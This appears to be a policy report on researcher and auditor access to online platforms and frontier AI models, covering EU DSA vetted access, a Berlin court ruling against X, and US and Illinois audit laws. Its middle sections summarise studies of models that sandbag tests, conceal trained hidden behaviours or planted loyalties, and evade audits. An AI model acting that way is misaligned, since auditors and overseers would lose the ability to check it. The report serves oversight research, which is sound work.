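A platform can ask for changes only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. If it claims such a danger, it must substantiate the claim and propose another way to provide access. The regulator then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions it has already set would prevent that harm. According to the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations do not justify automatic refusal, but they may justify stricter conditions.

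The strictest arrangement is a secure environment, a form of supervised access. Its operator must log who opened what and supply enough computing power for the project. Platforms must also provide documentation, such as codebooks and records of changes, and cannot dictate which software researchers use to analyse the data.

Journalists are mostly shut out because a newsroom is not a research organisation. A reporter would need a university or research institute to lead the application, and might still see only the published results.

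### The first year of vetted access

The detailed rules took effect at the end of October 2025. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application that the two researchers and a colleague submitted on 28 October, the day the website opened. They wanted TikTok's data on political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. In February 2026 Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application on five of seven points. For example, the researchers had not proved their status because they had submitted documents in a language that the regulator does not officially use.

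They had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose assessment turned out to be only an opinion. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is a legal procedure with a much higher standard of proof than a research grant, and that university lawyers and data protection staff should help prepare it from the start. They accept that sensitive data deserve strict safeguards. But their application was refused over the language of a document, which protected nobody's data, and the refusal came more than a year after the election.

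Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of these cases. When it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the strictest rules covered. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference that none had succeeded by mid-September. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that she also found the platforms' data catalogues superficial.

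Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote earlier that month in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. But AlgorithmWatch announced a request for the data, so Weller's account is probably right. If so, vetted access had revealed nothing about any platform in its first eleven months, and no platform had yet had an occasion to test the trade secret objection.

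### Public data and the ruling against X

Researchers have had more success with Article 40(12), which covers data that anyone can already see on a platform, such as posts and share counts. They want it in bulk through a software interface because collecting millions of posts by hand is impractical. They apply directly to the platform, and no regulator vets them.

X rejects about three quarters of the applications that researchers report to a tracking project, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to Bruns. The European Commission found that X accepted only 4.7 percent and fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. According to Tech Policy Press, the failings the Commission examined included narrow eligibility rules, low limits on the amount of data and a ban on researchers collecting it themselves.

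Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, applied to X in November 2025 for public data on Hungary's parliamentary election, due in April 2026. X refused on 12 December. A lower court in Berlin ruled that it had no jurisdiction because X's European company is in Ireland. On 17 February the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) overturned that decision and ordered X to give the nonprofit access to the data until 30 June, with no limit on volume.

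The judge held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce in court without waiting for the Commission to act. They can sue where they do their research, because the harm occurs there. The judge rejected X's argument that only individuals could be researchers, holding that the law also covers organisations. X had also argued that the nonprofit was an activist organisation, but the judge held that political aims do not stop an organisation from doing research.

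The case reported in Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) did not involve vetted access, although the article described the researchers as "vetted". The judge ordered X to provide only data that was already public, and cited this in explaining why the order would not burden the company unfairly. The ruling is therefore weak support for anyone seeking a platform's internal data. It is also provisional and does not bind other German courts.

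Suing quickly mattered as much as the law. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by staff of the groups that brought the case, reports that the same nonprofit lost an earlier case over Germany's 2025 election because it waited too long to sue. The second time, it set X strict deadlines and sued five days after X refused.

Elon Musk responded to the ruling on X: "We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want." The researchers needed the posts themselves to find out whether anyone was running coordinated fake accounts during the campaign. The ranking algorithm would not have shown this.

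### When the product is a model

A clinical trial report describes a drug that stays the same, because a company generally needs the regulator's permission to change an approved medicine. An AI developer can retrain a model, rewrite its instructions or loosen its safeguards within hours, so last month's test report may describe a product that no longer exists. Publishing test reports as the medicines agency does would still help, provided that each report identifies the version tested and the developer has to test again after a significant change. Platform law deals with change better, because access lasts for a period and includes records of what the company altered.

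The other difference is that a copy of a trial report is not the drug, whereas a copy of a model file is the product itself. The medicines and chemicals rules are therefore good precedents for releasing test results but poor ones for releasing weights. The closest precedent for weights is the secure environment, which proposals for auditing advanced AI borrow. If a test report reveals a way around a model's safeguards, officials could black out the method and publish the failure rate, much as US law protects a manufacturing process but makes the safety study public.

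Article 40 will soon apply directly to an AI company. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI must comply from January 2027. Vetted researchers will be able to request internal data, for example on how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that OpenAI's duty to assess risks may extend to the chat function as a "related system", but this is unsettled.

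The right also covers only data, so a regulator probably could not use it to make OpenAI let researchers run the weights. The public route will probably yield less than it does on X, because most of what ChatGPT writes appears only in private conversations.

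## Access rules for outside audits of advanced AI

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the question they are trying to answer, and the developer holds nearly all of it. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot with a report saying that the model refused 98 percent of 500 dangerous requests and that a committee reviewed the results before release. An auditor could ask whether the 98 percent figure is accurate, whether the developer trained the model to do something the report leaves out, such as slanting its answers against AI regulation, and whether the committee really did the review.

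### Levels of access

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the model gave each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and run the model file and fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term outside-the-box access for access to material around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

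When they wrote, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access. They objected mainly that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so black-box tests can find failures but cannot rule them out. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000. An auditor who tries 10,000 random conversations has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, but a product with a million conversations a day would misbehave about ten times a day.

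White-box access makes the search less random, because the auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer. It can also give stronger evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect even-handed answers but can't be sure they are typical. With access to the model's internal signals, the auditor can check whether they differ at all between conservative and liberal users, and if they don't, the model has no basis for pandering.

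*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence about the actual system, with less risk than deeper access. This modest claim is compatible with Casper's argument. The practical issue is which questions need more than the minimum, and researchers have since tested this on models in which they planted faults.

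### Rerunning a published test

The 98 percent figure is the easiest of the invented developer's claims to check. It means that the model answered 10 of the 500 dangerous requests. The auditor sends 500 similar requests and counts again. If the model answers 25, the developer needs to explain the difference, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a hundred attempts.

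The comparison is fair only if the auditor has the same version of the model, the same standing instructions and the same rule for what counts as a refusal. The auditor also needs to know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request, since a user who gets past the filter faces the model alone. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts switching off such filters and questioning a version of the model not trained to refuse as forms of black-box access, though ordinary customers can do neither. The developer's records matter too, because only they would show whether it ran the test six times and published the best result.

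A successful rerun does not prove that the test was good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Claims about what a model cannot do are harder to check, because a model can perform below its ability in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities in some tests, and another team tried to find those two. The second team judged only one of the five correctly from transcripts, prompts and the models' internal signals, and it suspected all three honest models. When it could also fine-tune the models, it judged two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

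Fine-tuning did much better at bringing out the hidden abilities. One correct worked example was enough to restore full performance in the models that hid their abilities, although it sometimes improved the honest models too. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can therefore fine-tune it before measuring its abilities, without having to decide whether it was hiding anything. The researchers caution that abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to bring out.

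### Looking for a hidden behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to find out which tools help an auditor most. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

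The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat. The best tool used a helper model to write many passages of plain text for the target model to continue, which raised the rate to 58 percent. Tools that read or altered the model's internal signals did less well, and one meant to steer the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 percent.

These results weaken Casper's case for white-box access, at least with current tools. However, the agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a team of specialists might make better use of the internal signals. Auditors may also need more access than the public product gives them. The best tools were black-box, meaning they did not use the model's internals, but they required the auditor to bypass the usual chat format, which a chatbot's website does not normally allow.

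Even the best tool failed to produce a correct guess in 42 percent of runs. Its success depended heavily on how the target had learned the behaviour. It succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned from written descriptions of the behaviour, but was barely better than ordinary chat on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the strongest training against confessing.

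The training data may be more useful to an auditor than the weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when the auditor did, whereas checking the training data flagged suspicious examples. An auditor of the invented chatbot could likewise search its training data for conversations about AI regulation instead of guessing which question would reveal the slant. The recent evidence therefore supports Casper's argument for outside-the-box access more strongly than the argument for white-box access. The auditor would still need records of the training run to be sure the developer had handed over all the data.

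### Checking that a safety review took place

Even full access to a model will not show an auditor whether a committee met. For that, the auditor needs the dated test files, the minutes, the release approval and the rules the committee was supposed to follow. If the test files are dated after the approval, the committee cannot have reviewed them before approving the release.

Staff interviews fill in what documents omit. Meeting minutes are unlikely to record that a committee had twenty minutes to read 300 pages, or that a manager removed an objection from the draft. Employees may tell an auditor such things if they can talk without a manager in the room.

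The easiest substitute for direct access is an assurance from the company. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Asking for such an assurance could reveal a large discrepancy, but only if the company answers honestly.

### What outside evaluators get now

Frontier developers let some outsiders test their models before release, on terms the developers set. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with a view of the model's written reasoning, and had little information about the model and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing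 tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that fail.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Their reading is only a proposal, so a developer can still argue that black-box access is enough. During a longer test, the developer may also change the model and release a version that the evaluators never saw.

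Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights or staff interviews, so a developer could dispute a request for either.

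### Six access rules

The table compares six ways to give more outsiders access. Some do not yet exist for frontier models, so the entries describe how each would most likely work.

| Rule | Who gets in | What they see | What they may publish | Who pays | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory publication | Everyone | Reports that the developer writes and redacts | Anything in the reports | Developer | Little, because the developer chooses the redactions |
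| Safety-data exception in public records law | Anyone who sends a request | Test results and incident records that a public body holds | Everything released | Public body | A way around safeguards, if officials fail to remove it |
| Vetted researchers | Academics whom a regulator approves | Internal data, and possibly the model through a controlled interface | Findings, without secrets or personal data | Researchers' funders, and the developer for the interface | Personal data and unpublished methods |
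| Supervised access | People whom the developer or a regulator admits | The model's internals, without a copy | Results that the supervisor has checked | Developer for the facility, auditor or regulator for staff | Design details, and in bad cases parts of the weights |
| Accredited auditors | Firms with a licence | Records, systems and sometimes staff | A report with redactions | Developer | Trade secrets, if an auditor also works for a rival |
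| Legal protection for good-faith testers | Anyone who follows the rules | The public product | Findings, once the developer has had time to fix the flaw | Testers | A working way around safeguards |

Mandatory publication gives the public claims but no way to check them. It is the most common rule, and California already has it. Publication would be more useful if developers also had to state how many times they ran each test and how they scored the answers.

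A safety-data exception would apply the US rule on chemical safety studies to AI test results, but US lawmakers are moving toward less disclosure. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts incident reports, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from the state's records law. A bill in Congress would exempt the most detailed assessments from the federal records law.

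The EU gives vetted researchers access to platform data. If lawmakers extended this access to frontier models, researchers with no commercial ties to the developer could examine them, but the process would probably be too slow for testing before release.

Supervised access concerns the conditions under which auditors work, so lawmakers can combine it with other rules. Casper and colleagues describe several versions. In one, auditors run their own tests through a software interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. In another, they develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real model and data. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly relies on site visits to check nuclear facilities.

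People who test a public chatbot without the developer's permission have the least protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the federal hacking law, but a developer can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of its terms. The policy concerns security flaws, so someone who tests a chatbot for political slant cannot count on it. A legal safe harbour would cost little and would let many more people try to reproduce published results, but it would not let them look inside the model or the company.

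### Laws on accredited auditors

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the law's safety rules. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the law does not mention interviews with staff. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. The developer must publish the report within 30 days with its own redactions, and state officials who ask for the report may receive only the redacted version. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to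 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which six members of both parties introduced on 23 July. The bill has two kinds of audit:

- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework.
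- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and other safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

The difference matters because a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. Both kinds of auditor could have access to documents, records, staff and systems. The licensed verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access, and federal officials could read its unredacted report. Officials could ask for a review of the redactions if they thought the public version hid too much, but a journalist could not.

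The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement, and this is the first time it has backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The House referred the bill to two committees the day its sponsors introduced it, and it has not become law.

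Other states are working on rules for who may audit AI systems. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. One has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and the other creates a registry and bars unregistered firms from selling AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The Assure Act, a California bill, would go further by placing outside safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

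*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the year's most prominent research proposal, calls for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices as well as their models. Its contributors come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. Some of these organisations could end up doing the audits, so they know the work but also stand to gain from demand for it.

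### Theft of weights

Developers fear that an auditor could leak a model's weights, and that whoever obtained them could remove its safeguards. The strongest reply is that auditors rarely need a copy. They can work through a controlled interface or in a secure room without taking the weights away, and confidentiality agreements with penalties can cover what they learn. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could reduce the risk to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees. They add that employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors do, since companies regularly recruit researchers from competitors.

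But a controlled interface can leak information too. Casper and colleagues warn that the results of some calculations on the weights could let an auditor reconstruct them. The probabilities of the next word can also reveal a model's size and design. So a developer will have good reason to refuse some tests, and someone has to judge whether it is protecting the weights or hiding a bad result. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could describe the refusal in its report, and the attorney general could sue for access, though the developer could probably release its next model before the lawsuit ended.

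### Misuse of findings

An audit report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals. The usual practice is to publish the failure rate and withhold the method until there is a fix. Evaluators who have a version of the model without safeguards could also misuse it, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Temporary accounts and logs of what each evaluator does would reduce that risk.

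The remaining problem is who decides what is dangerous to publish. The Illinois law gives that decision to the developer, which must describe and justify its redactions but need not convince anyone before publishing. The federal bill's review of redactions is better, but it depends on officials wanting the public to know more. Some flaws may also have no fix, so a rule that delays publication until a flaw is fixed could keep them secret permanently.

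### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, but lawmakers can limit this dependence. Illinois and the federal bill both forbid auditors and developers to hold a financial interest in each other, and both forbid payment that depends on the results. The federal bill adds licences, which officials must revoke if a verifier loses its independence or its methods become obsolete, and a yearly report to Congress on the market for verifiers. The rule on obsolete methods also responds to Krywko's worry in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

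Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's false accounts and collapsed as a result, as proof that auditors have a lot to lose. That risk did not keep Andersen honest, however. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, supports the federal bill as a step forward but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and a duty to keep records as events happen.

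The federal bill lets developers choose their own verifiers. Since few companies spend $10 billion on AI in three years, losing one of them as a client could cost a verifier much of its income. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless a verifier's wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. This might persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it removes much of the threat of lawsuits, which helps keep accountants careful. A regulator could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, so Congress would not need a new way to collect the money.

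### Two designs compared

A 2025 bill would require developers of models above the same computing threshold to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government would receive the evidence itself, whereas the FRONTIER Act would send licensed verifiers to the developer.

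Either design would work for checking the invented chatbot's 98 percent refusal rate. A licensed verifier could ask for the test files and rerun the test on the developer's systems, although up to six months might pass between its reports. Federal officials with the weights could rerun the test at any time, if they had the computers and staff to run a frontier model. The public would see the verifier's result in a redacted report, but would see the officials' result only if they published it. They might not, since the administration has refused to release its own seven-page review framework.

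The federal programme would be more likely to find a slant against AI regulation. Its bill explicitly covers training data and weights, so officials could search the data and fine-tune the model without arguing over whether they are allowed to. The FRONTIER Act gives access to "systems" and "all other information reasonably necessary", and a developer could argue that the verifier needs only existing test results. Neither design would guarantee that a slant is found, since the best tool in the AuditBench experiment failed in four runs out of ten.

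The FRONTIER Act would make it easier than the 2025 bill to check whether the committee did its review. A verifier could read the minutes and question attendees, and the yearly compliance audit would examine the company's internal controls. The 2025 bill lists technical material, which would not obviously include minutes or interviews. Officials with the complete model on their own computers might still not know who approved its release.

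Congress could combine the two by naming training data, fine-tuning and the weights in the FRONTIER Act's access clause and requiring verifiers to use them under supervision at the developer's premises. That would give auditors the evidence for all three questions without creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen. It would do little for journalists unless Congress also removed the bill's exemption from the records law for reports and supporting material the government receives.
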